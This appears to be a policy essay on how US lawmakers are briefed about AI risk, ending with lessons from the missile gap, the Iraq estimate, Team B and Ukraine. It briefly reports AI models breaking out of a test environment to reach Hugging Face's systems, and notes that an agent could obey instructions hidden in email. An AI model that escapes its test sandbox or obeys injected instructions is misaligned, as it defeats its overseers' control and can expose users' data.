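Two of Schumer's three all-senators briefings in 2023 were unclassified, though the public could not attend either. Antonio Torralba, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave the first, an introduction to AI, in June. Many of the advances that senators heard about are now obsolete, according to Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous*.

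That autumn Schumer and his three co-hosts held nine AI Insight Forums, where outside guests spoke privately to senators and staff. More than 60 senators came to the first, on 13 September, to hear executives including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Schumer said afterwards that participants agreed on a role for government in regulating AI, federal help for innovation, and guardrails against problems such as bias.

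That agreement was very broad. An attendee told Fortune (2023) that many also supported some kind of independent assessment of AI systems, but that IBM's chief executive opposed the licensing that other companies favoured. Three years later, Congress is still debating licensing as part of the MONITOR Act.

Several senators objected to the format. Josh Hawley stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren complained that senators asked no questions and that tech companies were getting "special treatment". Schumer replied that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field, and compared the process to the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, Fortune reported. He did not explain in that reply why he had kept the press out.

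Attendance fell after the famous executives had appeared. *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists the senators who attended at least part of each later session. Besides the four hosts, 11 came on 8 November for elections, privacy and liability, and five on 29 November for transparency and copyright. On 6 December, two came to the forum on "doomsday scenarios" and five to the one on national security. Amy Klobuchar attended on all three dates, but she had introduced a bill on AI in political advertising in May, months before the forums began. If the most regular attendees were already working on AI, the forums may have informed them without changing many minds.

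The guest lists were more varied than the first forum suggested, with industry the largest group but not a majority. After six forums, Miller had counted 108 guests, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The total reached 127 after the seventh, including 13 from labour unions, and the last two forums together had another 38.

The balance was much worse on national security, where only two civil liberties groups and one union joined many technology and defence companies. Schumer mentioned China, its government or its investors eight times in opening remarks of about 450 words, then put the first questions to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Schmidt and most of the industry guests asked for more government money to develop military AI. Matthew Biggs, the union president, objected that Congress should not spend billions on "something that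 we're not even sure about". According to Miller, the group spent little time on the risks of expanding military AI.

The doomsday forum had a better mix of guests. Schumer asked all 17 to state, in 30 seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence, and their "p(hope)". Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that studies such risks, gave a double-digit figure for p(doom). Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, would not give a number and compared the risk to other unproven ones, such as physicists creating a black hole in a particle accelerator.

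Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, noticed that almost all the guests who answered zero had a financial interest in AI. This is a reason to discount their answers, but it doesn't make them wrong, and people who work for safety organisations have a career interest in the opposite answer. It would have been more useful to ask each guest what evidence would change their number, so that senators could later check whether it had appeared. A sceptic in 2023 might have named models escaping their test environments, as OpenAI's did in July 2026.

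Public hearings have smaller audiences but leave a much better record. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2023), the official transcript of a subcommittee hearing that July, lists five senators as present. Anyone can read the questions put to Russell, one of the witnesses, and his answers. The only records of the December forum are the written statements and what participants later told reporters. The same subcommittee heard from former OpenAI and Google employees in September 2024, and Hendrix (2024) published a transcript the next day.

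### The House roundtable and the Sanders briefing

On 16 April 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable, which is less formal than a hearing, on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Members talked with executives, academics and companies that use AI. According to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026), members raised almost every AI issue. James Walkinshaw worried about federal workers putting sensitive data into chatbots, William Timmons asked about fake pornographic images, and John McGuire feared that an AI system might refuse a lethal military order on moral grounds. Eric Burlison asked how districts could attract AI companies.

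Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel felt "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's top Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would put common-sense guardrails in place. Members of both parties were already alarmed, five months before the public warnings of September. But the roundtable covered so many topics that nobody could press a witness on any of them for long. It is useful mainly as a record of what members wanted to know, which an organiser could use to plan a narrower session.

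Sanders's private briefing for senators on 16 September was much narrower. He scheduled one hour for Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, and no company was due to speak, according to Stan's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (2026). He was also promoting a bill he had announced two weeks earlier, which would permanently ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described him as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

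None of the three speakers was known as a sceptic of catastrophic risk. Sanders had chosen a similar panel for an event in April. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists to Warn of Threat* reported that the four American and Chinese scientists on that panel, including Tegmark, all agreed that Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction from AI was not overstated. A senator who doubted the danger would have learned more from watching Hinton answer a well-informed critic, though an organiser may reasonably want to balance the companies' access to senators.

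Cotra's evidence was probably the easiest to check. She had helped investigate how OpenAI's models broke out of a test to reach Hugging Face's systems. METR, an independent group that tests AI models, had published a report on the investigation in late August, so staff could read it before the session and ask OpenAI about it afterwards. Hinton's and Tegmark's forecasts are much harder to check.

As he left the closed session at the Capitol, Hinton warned that perhaps a year was left to set limits on AI, according to Fourlis (2026), in *O «νονός του AI» σε κλειστή συνεδρίαση στο Καπιτώλιο*. Tegmark was pleased with the reception. Cirrone (2026), in *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*, reported that he said concern was finally breaking through in Washington and called for an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves medicines. It is unclear which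 senators attended, how many came, or whether any changed their position.

Any effect of a briefing is hard to detect because lawmakers' concern was already rising. Reuters' *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules after Anthropic researchers warn* (2026) reported on 11 September that a growing number of lawmakers wanted new rules after two Anthropic researchers publicly warned of human extinction. In Solender's *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026), a House Democrat said, "We should absolutely act, and act with urgency." The public warning had reached far more lawmakers than an hour-long private briefing could.

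Little legislation followed. Two days before the briefing, Gold and Wu wrote that bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee could advance that week (*AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, 2026). By 29 September the talks had stalled. Ted Cruz, the committee's chair, said he and Klobuchar still had no agreement and any committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The same day, AI executives met President Trump at the White House, and Speaker Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

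This doesn't prove the briefing failed. Two weeks is a short time, and senators who accept a danger can still disagree about the remedy. Cruz said he was working on catastrophic biological and nuclear risks, a far narrower subject than a ban on superintelligence. If the senators who attended already believed AI was dangerous, a session on the terms of the Commerce bill might have helped more.

### Congress's research services and the missing technology office

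Most offices turn to the Congressional Research Service for a written answer that doesn't come from a company or a campaign. Its analysts set out options without recommending any. Outside experts can point out mistakes in its general reports, which Congress has required it to publish since 2018, but not in its confidential replies to individual members.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has more power to find things out because it can demand records from agencies, and it also makes recommendations. It expanded its science and technology team in 2019 and now writes technology assessments as well as audits. Its access to intelligence agencies is weaker. A 2011 intelligence directive tells them to cooperate with GAO but lets them withhold some information about core intelligence work. GAO could therefore audit how the Commerce Department tests models more easily than it could audit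 the NSA's classified tests.

A public test can have effects quickly. CBS News reported in November 2026 that the four platforms that drafted terrorist plans for government investigators were ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate homeland security committee, was soon preparing hearings. In April, House members had seen a model with safeguards refuse such a request. The new test adds to that demonstration because it used ordinary commercial products. As with the demonstration, it matters whether specialists judged the answers useful. The hearings should establish this, along with how the investigators worded their requests. Senators can at least ask about this in public, with the companies there to reply.

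Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to study technical questions of this kind, and stopped funding it in 1995, when a new Republican majority was cutting the budget. The office produced around 750 studies. Its governing board had equal numbers of members from each party and each chamber, which gave both parties some reason to trust the results.

OTA also had experience with secret evidence. It gave Congress a classified study of President Reagan's planned missile defences in 1987, then spent months negotiating with the Pentagon over what it could publish. The public version, *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* (1988), left out material on how the Soviet Union might defeat the system. Lawmakers still had an assessment of a secret programme by technical staff who didn't work for the department seeking the funding, and nobody in Congress has quite that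 role for AI.

Supporters of reviving OTA argue that a permanent staff could build up knowledge between crises and wouldn't depend on companies for explanations. Opponents say OTA was slow, duplicated other agencies' work, and favoured one side in some of its work. In a 2019 review, the National Academy of Public Administration instead recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service and creating a new office to advise Congress on science and technology. The law that created OTA is still in force, so Congress would only need to fund it. In 2019 the House included $6 million for OTA in a spending bill, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate.

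The strongest objection to reviving the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) for AI is that it would be too slow. OTA's large studies often took more than a year, by which time a report on frontier models would describe systems nobody was using. A revived office would be more useful if it wrote short memos, kept a few engineers with security clearances available for briefings, and saved long studies for subjects that change slowly, such as how to license a dangerous technology.

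### Fellows and who pays them

Some congressional offices get technical help from fellows, specialists who usually work there for a year and are paid by an outside funder. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run a fellowship programme since 1973. TechCongress places technologists, and the Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who work on AI and biotechnology. An office that cannot match an AI company's salary can therefore get an engineer at no cost. If a senator's only fellow with a security clearance is one of these engineers, the office's only technical expert who can read a secret assessment may be someone paid by an outside funder.

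In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI fellows in congressional offices through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving and backed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had ties to leading AI companies. Critics said the fellows drew attention to distant catastrophes and to licensing rules that would protect those companies from smaller competitors. Horizon denied promoting any policy agenda. Two months later Bordelon reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia had helped fund AI fellows in the Senate through AAAS.

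A funder can influence an office without giving instructions, by choosing which kind of expert to pay for. But without these fellows, many offices would have no expert at all and would depend more on lobbyists. Congress could pay for the posts itself. Until it does, offices could publicly name each fellow's funders and keep fellows off matters that directly affect those funders.

### Lawmakers' own access to AI tools

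Lawmakers can learn something about AI by using it, but Senate rules limit them to older kinds of product. In March 2026 the Senate approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot for official work. According to a memo published by 404 Media, each employee could have a free licence for either ChatGPT or Gemini, and could also use Copilot for free. The memo suggested using Copilot to edit documents, do research and prepare briefing material. The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* reports that House staff may also use Claude, citing the POPVOX Foundation, which works on modernising Congress.

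The more advanced tools were still off limits to Senate offices in September, McDaniel reported for NPR. These include agents, which can work for hours on a computer, write and run programs, and decide what to do next, while a chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one. Someone who has only used a chatbot may find it hard to picture how a model could break out of a test, or how one person could run a hacking campaign.

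The ban has good security reasons. An agent with access to a senator's email could leak it or follow instructions that an attacker had hidden in a message. But these risks apply to office machines that hold real data. The Senate could let members and staff try agents on a few separate computers with invented documents, with an engineer there to explain any failures. An afternoon of watching an agent succeed at some tasks and fail oddly at others would probably teach them more than another talk.

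The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight* (2026) reported that lawmakers and aides were using the approved AI tools to write speeches, draft amendments and prepare questions for hearings. An aide could ask a company's chatbot what to ask that company's chief executive. The answer might be good, and the aide could check it for gaps by asking a rival's model the same thing. It is hard to know how many offices do this, because Congress's rules on AI are mostly not public, as FedScoop noted.

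### Who gets heard, and the charge of capture

Companies have the most people available to talk to Congress. More than 450 organisations reported lobbying on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before, according to OpenSecrets, a group that tracks money in politics. The count includes hospitals, universities and others with a passing interest in AI, and US disclosure forms don't show how often each organisation met a member or what it said. The figures are therefore a better measure of how fast AI lobbying grew than of who had influence.

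"Capture" means that an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and found that 15 mentioned agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss. Nine mentioned information management, such as what a company reveals and when. The sample was small, and the interviews recorded what experts worried about, not how often it happened. Still, briefings are well suited to both methods of capture, since the briefer chooses the subject and usually holds the evidence.

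Critics of the Insight Forums made this charge early. Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, argued that Congress was limiting who took part in the conversation. Another version is that companies exaggerate the danger of AI to get rules that only they can afford to follow. According to Miller, other participants quickly rejected this claim when it came up at the doomsday forum. OpenAI's support for the Commerce Committee talks in 2026 fits the theory, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is real. IBM's opposition to licensing in 2023 could be self-interested too, so legislators can't settle a technical question by working out who profits from the answer.

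The case for hearing from companies is that they know about their unreleased models. That knowledge gives them much less of an advantage in judging how Congress should regulate those models. Members could ask companies for test results and incident records, and give more of the time for policy advice to people with less at stake. Universities are the obvious place to find such people, but they supplied only about one in eight guests at the first six forums.

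Some influence is harder to see than a guest list. In September 2026 AI companies and advocacy groups were already commenting on the draft Commerce bill while its text was still unpublished, Semafor reported. A professor who wasn't on the distribution list could not point out a bad definition in it. Safety advocates had the same privilege as the companies, so this wasn't simply a case of industry capture, but it did favour organisations with staff in Washington. (Advocacy groups also brief members of parliament in Britain.)

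### Experiments on informing legislators

Researchers have run several experiments on how politicians respond to information. The closest to this subject is *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (2023) by Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff. Working with a think tank, they emailed 7,355 US state legislators about AI policy. Some received a story about a person affected by AI, some received expert information, and others received a plainer message. The researchers also varied whether the emails stressed ethics or economic competition, then tracked who opened the links and signed up for a webinar.

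Stories and expert information both attracted more interest than the plain message, and neither was clearly better. A briefer who has a good example should therefore use it, and needn't assume that politicians find technical material boring. But a click doesn't show that a lawmaker was persuaded, and the researchers could not see whether anyone later voted differently.

Adam Zelizer's *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?* (2018) came closer to real decisions. He randomly chose which members of a US state legislature would receive a briefing on pending bills, and those who received one were more likely to cosponsor the bill. In *Is Position-Taking Contagious?* (2019), he found that the briefings also affected legislators who shared an office with someone who had been briefed. Cosponsoring is a small commitment, and party leaders had not staked their reputations on most of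 these bills. Even so, the experiments are the best evidence that a short briefing can change what legislators do.

Learning what constituents think can also change how legislators vote. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson polled people in New Mexico about a spending proposal and gave the results, including figures for each member's own district, to a randomly chosen half of the state House. *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011) reports that these members were more likely to vote as their constituents wished. This suggests that, on AI, legislators may respond to a poll of their constituents as readily as to an expert.

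The largest policy effect comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Hjort, Moreira and colleagues ran experiments with officials from 2,150 municipalities. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of studies, gave more weight to larger studies, and updated their beliefs when they heard the findings. Telling mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters.

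A tax letter is about as easy a case as a researcher could choose, because it is cheap, it brings in money, few people object to it, and a mayor can order it without a vote. A senator who accepts that frontier models need outside testing still has to persuade a committee, both chambers and the president, so a 10-point effect on that senator's opinion might not visibly change the law.

Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues found a less encouraging result in *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (2019). They showed 954 Danish politicians simple figures on how satisfied people were with two providers of a service, such as two schools, and asked which did better. The task was easy when the providers had neutral names. When the labels showed that one was public and the other private, politicians made more mistakes if the right answer went against their views on privatisation. Giving them more evidence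 strengthened the influence of their prior views, although the researchers had expected it to overcome the bias.

The Brazilian and Danish results are compatible, because mayors had little reason to hold a strong view on reminder letters, while Danish politicians had argued about privatisation for years. AI in 2026 falls between the two. Republicans and Democrats have both expressed alarm about dangerous models, so a briefing on what a model can do may still change minds. The arguments over regulation, export controls and relations with China are older, and more briefings on those may only give each side more to quote. This is a reason to brief members before their parties take a firm position.

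The parties already use research differently. Furnas, LaPira and Wang (2025), in *Partisan Disparities in the Use of Science in Policy*, examined documents from congressional committees and think tanks spanning more than two decades. Democratic-controlled committees were about 1.8 times as likely to cite scientific research as Republican-controlled ones, and the two sides seldom cited the same papers. These findings suggest that a briefer should ask each side which experts it trusts before choosing the speakers, though they don't show that Republicans would ignore a good briefing on AI.

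### How far the results apply to secret briefings

In all these experiments, politicians received information that they could check, discuss and repeat. An aide could look up the original study, a rival could dispute it, and a journalist could call the researchers. None of the experiments tested a classified briefing, where most of these checks are unavailable.

Secrecy may make a claim more persuasive than it should be. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) showed people foreign policy documents that appeared to be either secret or public. People judged the same information to be of higher quality when they thought it had been secret. The participants were members of the public, and a senator who has attended classified briefings for years may be harder to impress. The effect is more worrying for the many members who rarely enter a SCIF, plenty of whom would be at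 an AI briefing for all senators.

A briefer also has less to fear from a mistake when the public can't hear it. For *The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015), Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters to a random group within a sample of 1,169 state legislators, warning that fact-checkers could damage their reputations. Legislators who received the warning were less likely to have their accuracy publicly questioned during the election campaign that followed. If the prospect of public correction makes politicians more careful, it probably does the same for officials and company staff. In a classified session, that pressure has to come from cleared aides, other agencies, or the briefer's own superiors.

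Information from a classified briefing would also spread less than Zelizer found. A senator convinced by a secret assessment can't explain it to an office-mate who lacks access, or give voters the real reason for a vote. The senator can only say that the evidence is alarming and ask to be believed. Colleagues will then judge the claim by how much they trust the senator, which in practice often depends on whether they belong to the same party.

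In a closed briefing, members can ask basic questions or admit they were wrong without the exchange becoming public. This could make them more willing to change their minds, particularly on a subject many feel they don't understand well, though the experiments didn't measure this. An unclassified private session offers the same advantage and also lets staff check the claims afterward.

Congress could measure the effect of its own briefings. For a briefing open to the whole Senate, the organisers could hold the same session on two days and draw lots for who attends first. Between the two sessions, every senator would answer a few factual questions and say how confident they were. With at most 50 senators in each group, the survey would detect only large effects. Some senators would also refuse to take part, and some who had attended would discuss the briefing with those who had not. The results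 would still be better evidence than a leader's count of attendance.

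## How to test a secret assessment

A legislator who can't see the evidence for a secret claim can still ask how officials arrived at it. Older assessments, which outsiders can now check against the facts, suggest what to ask. Two, on Soviet missiles and Iraqi weapons, were badly wrong. Another correctly warned that Russia would invade Ukraine, so distrusting every secret warning would also have been a serious mistake.

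### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a weapon that could carry a nuclear warhead to American cities. That November the US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint judgement on one question that also records dissents. They judged that the Soviets could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier if they rushed. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961.

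Nobody had solid evidence for the figure of 500. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a chapter by the journalist Fred Kaplan that traces the figure to an earlier scare about bombers. American observers had counted 28 long-range bombers at a Moscow air display in 1955, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed and that the factory built them in batches of ten. CIA economists then studied the tail numbers in photographs. They found numbers ending in 20 to 24 and 30 to 34 but none ending in 25 to 29, so the batches were of five and production was about half what the Air Force thought. The bomber forecast collapsed, and according to Kaplan, the Air Force kept the figure of 500 but applied it to ICBMs instead.

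Two CIA analysts, Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, later compared the estimate approved in February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets really had:

| Date | Actual launchers | Agencies' joint projection | Air Force projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The Air Force wanted money for its own missiles, and a high estimate of the Soviet force helped its case. The Army and Navy were competing for the same money, so they had a reason to make the Soviet force look small. Their estimates were the lowest and the closest to the truth, but few people at the CIA or the Air Force took them seriously, partly because of that motive. A briefer's interest is a reason to examine a claim more closely, but it doesn't show whether the claim is true.

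Congress heard the most alarming version through leaks. In 1958 Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet tests. Symington, a former Air Force secretary with presidential ambitions, took him to see CIA director Allen Dulles. Dulles's staff had counted six ICBM tests. They looked into Lanphier's claim and suspected that his Air Force sources had included shorter-range missiles. Lanphier replied that six could not be right, since a missile needed at least twenty tests before anyone could rely on it, and the Soviets were expected to deploy a hundred soon. His reasoning was good, but the error was in the deployment forecast, not the test count.

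Symington then warned President Eisenhower that his own agencies were misleading him. Eisenhower did not tell him about the U-2, a spy plane that had been photographing Soviet territory since 1956. Dulles told two Senate committees in January 1960 that the Air Force expected a larger force, so Kaplan slightly overstates the secrecy when he writes that nobody in the Senate knew how widely the agencies disagreed. By then Symington and other Democrats had been attacking the administration over the gap for some time.

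The administration had also changed its method. Earlier figures described what the Soviets could build, but from January 1960 officials described what the Soviets would probably build, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The change was an improvement, but it looked suspicious. Lyndon Johnson, who chaired the hearing with Dulles, wanted to know why the "yardstick" had changed. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap that year, preferring the Air Force's figures to those he heard from administration officials. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistaken belief in the gap. He told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than Americans' belief in Soviet power.

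Meanwhile, CIA analysts had begun to ask what other evidence they should see if the forecast were true. One of them, Roland Inlow, worked out that a force of 500 missiles would need up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories, but there was no sign of either. The Air Force had its own list of suspected launch sites, which it had not shared with the committee responsible for the evidence. Dulles ordered the agencies to cooperate. The committee examined about 95 places and could confirm only one, the known test range.

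The first successful Corona spy satellite brought back more usable film in August 1960 than all 24 U-2 flights together. Over the following year, improved photographs showed that many suspected sites were empty or barely under construction. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in spring 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. The agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers that June. In September, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) cut the figure to between 10 and 25 and forecast 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, a range that included the eventual 91. The Air Force dissented again and said about 50 were already in place.

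The agencies had good coverage of only a little over half of the likely deployment areas, but that was enough to make a large hidden force improbable. Suppose the Soviets had 48 launchers in six complexes of eight, and each complex had an even chance of lying in a well-covered area. The chance of all six lying elsewhere would be one half to the sixth power, or 1 in 64. For 160 launchers in 20 complexes, it would be about one in a million. This calculation assumes that the Soviets did not place the sites to avoid cameras, but some Air Force officers believed they did. Generals at the bomber command told colleagues that missiles were hidden in barns and medieval monasteries, which photographs of empty fields could not disprove. Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates the definitive proof that Siberia was not full of missiles to late 1961. The United States had more deployed ICBMs than the Soviet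 Union at that time, as it had throughout the supposed gap.

### The Iraq estimate of 2002

In September 2002, as Congress debated a war with Iraq, four Democratic senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. These estimates usually took three to six months, but the agencies finished this one in about three weeks, mostly from papers they had already written. They skipped the usual review by outside experts, who would only have been an "amen chorus", a senior official later told investigators.

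The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) found that most of the major judgements in the prewar intelligence estimate overstated the evidence or had no support in it. Analysts knew that Iraq had run weapons programmes before 1991, had lied to inspectors and was buying equipment with civilian and military uses. They did not know whether it had kept its old weapons or what the new equipment was for. They thought it was making weapons, and the estimate presented much of what they thought as fact.

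Some of the conclusions rested on a tower of earlier guesses. Analysts saw a particular type of tanker truck and took it as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. From this they inferred that Iraq might be moving chemical weapons around. From that they inferred that Iraq had restarted production and held as much as 500 tonnes, much of it new. They didn't carry the doubt at each step forward to the next. If each of three such steps had a 70% chance of being right given the one before, the conclusion would have had about a 34% chance of being right by that route. (The committee gave no such percentages, and an analyst could have had other evidence for the conclusion.)

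The estimate recorded dissents from the agencies best qualified to judge. The Department of Energy, which has the government's nuclear experts, thought Iraq's aluminium tubes were probably not for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. The Air Force thought Iraq's small drones were mainly for reconnaissance, not for spraying germs.

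Counting agencies would have misled a reader. The estimate said "most agencies" saw the tubes as part of the evidence for a nuclear programme, but that majority included the NSA and the agency that handled satellite images, which collect information and do not weigh every kind of evidence. The four agencies that do weigh every kind split two to two on the tubes.

On 4 October, three days after finishing the secret estimate, the government released a public paper with nearly the same main points. The committee compared the two:

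| Subject | Secret estimate | Public paper |
|---|---|---|
| Biological programme | "We judge" that all key parts are active | The same claim as a plain fact |
| Chemical stocks | Probably 100 to 500 tonnes, with "little specific information" | Probably a few hundred tonnes, with no mention of thin evidence |
| Aluminium tubes | Energy Department named as disagreeing | "Some" specialists disagree |
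| Drones | Air Force dissent in a footnote | No dissent |
| Biological attack on the United States | Likely only if the regime feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge | "Potentially against the U.S. Homeland", with no conditions |

The reasons for these changes were rather ordinary. The official in charge told his staff to avoid the word "we" because he didn't know whose name would be on the paper, and this removed "we judge" and "we assess". Officials also left out the names of dissenting agencies so that Iraq would not learn which cover stories Americans found believable. That is a real security concern, but writing "probably" would not have helped Iraq, and a 1998 public paper on the same subject had used the word. The committee found no evidence that political pressure had caused the analysts' errors. It left a later inquiry to examine whether officials' public statements had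 matched the intelligence.

Members of Congress could read the full secret text before they voted. In 2007, 22 senators said they had read it, while the offices of 38 said they had not or could not recall, according to The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report*. The true number may have been much lower, since senators had an obvious reason to claim they had read it. Aides who guarded the classified copies told the Washington Post in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. But the aides may not have seen every reading, and some senators may have relied on oral briefings.

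Bob Graham, who chaired the Senate intelligence committee, did read the assessment. PolitiFact's *When a briefing isn't as good as a book* reports that he voted against the war and cited the dissents from the State and Energy departments. Any senator with an hour to spare could have read the same doubts in a secure room. The Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23. Nobody can know how many votes a closer reading would have changed, and senators had other reasons for their choice.

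The weakest part of the estimate was its treatment of missing evidence. Analysts attributed the lack of clear signs of weapons to Iraq's skill at hiding them. When United Nations inspectors returned in late 2002 and found nothing at a suspected germ-weapons site, many analysts decided that the Iraqis had fooled the inspectors. No inspection could refute this theory, and the same was true of the generals' belief that missiles were hidden in monasteries.

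### Team B and the limits of rival analysis

An obvious way to test a secret assessment is to give the same secrets to a second group and ask for a different answer. The government tried this in 1976. A board of presidential advisers believed that the annual intelligence estimates understated Soviet progress, according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*. CIA director William Colby had refused to set up a rival team, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed. The agencies' analysts became Team A, and outsiders with access to the classified evidence became Team B. Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian, led Team B's panel on Soviet aims.

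The organisers chose panel members who already saw the Soviet Union as more threatening than the agencies did, and the panel reported that the agencies had been too relaxed. It expected a growing Soviet economy to support a rapid military build-up, but the economy was heading for trouble. The encyclopedia article *Team B* quotes the scholar Raymond Garthoff, who later judged that "virtually all of Team B's criticisms" had proved wrong.

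Team B was right that the analysis had a gap, though a critic who finds a real gap can still fill it with something worse. CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a critique in the agency's own files, called Team B's charges undocumented and far too simple but agreed that analysts had neglected Soviet motives. CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a later review, found that nearly all the effort had gone into counting capabilities, while analysts often assumed what the Soviets intended. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report with a sympathetic introduction, which argues that some of the bad habits the report criticised persist today.

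The CIA economists who studied the bombers had also challenged an official estimate, and they succeeded. They had new evidence in the tail numbers, and a photograph of a plane with the wrong number could have disproved their explanation. Team B relied much more on a different assumption about what the Soviets wanted. A committee that sets up a rival review of an AI assessment should therefore not choose only people who think the agencies are complacent, or only people who think they exaggerate. It should also ask both teams, before they start, what evidence would change their minds.

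### Ukraine, where the warning was right

From late 2021, American officials warned Congress, allies and the public that Russia was preparing to invade Ukraine. In December they gave reporters an unclassified document, with satellite images, describing plans for an attack by up to 175,000 troops early in 2022. On 18 February President Biden said he was convinced that Vladimir Putin had decided to invade, and Russia invaded on 24 February.

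Part of the warning was easy to check because commercial satellite companies sold pictures of the troops. When Russia announced on 15 February that some units were going home, outsiders could look for signs of it. Western governments said the force was still growing. Intent was harder to check, and allies disagreed about it. France's top general said after the invasion that his country's intelligence services, which had seen the same build-up, had thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine.

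US officials correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine but misjudged what would follow. General Mark Milley, the top US military officer, reportedly told lawmakers in closed briefings that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours of a full-scale attack, but it didn't. Good sources on Russian plans revealed little about how hard Ukrainians would fight, so lawmakers needed to judge the two claims separately, even though the same people made them. A briefer on AI could similarly have excellent information about a Chinese company's next model but no special insight into what the Chinese army would do with it.

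### Six questions to ask

These cases suggest six questions that a member can put to any briefer:

1. What did someone observe, and what did analysts infer from it?
2. Who disagrees, and how well do they know the subject?
3. What do the briefer and the briefer's agency gain if members believe the claim?
4. Which caveats, dissents and conditions did officials leave out of the public version?
5. What evidence would prove the claim wrong, and has anyone looked for it?
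6. Has a cleared outsider checked it, and who chose that person?

If there is time for only two questions, the first and fifth are probably the most useful. A briefer may refuse to identify a source but can usually say how many independent sources there are, how old the information is, and whether anyone had direct access to it. A senator could have learned, without being told the source's name, that most of the reporting on Iraq's supposed mobile germ laboratories came from one man whom American intelligence officers had never been able to question directly.

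The sixth question needs follow-up because outside reviews vary so much. In August 1959 a panel of missile scientists and officers noticed that the Soviets had carried out only 15 more tests since the previous November, when it had expected 20 to 30. It correctly concluded that there was no crash programme, but it still thought the Soviets could have 400 to 500 missiles by late 1962. Several of its members worked in the missile industry. The CIA's outside review of Iraq's aluminium tubes was much worse. The contractors saw only material that the CIA gave them, heard from no other agency, and finished in a day. A briefer who mentions an outside review should be able to say what the reviewers saw, how long they had, and where they disagreed.

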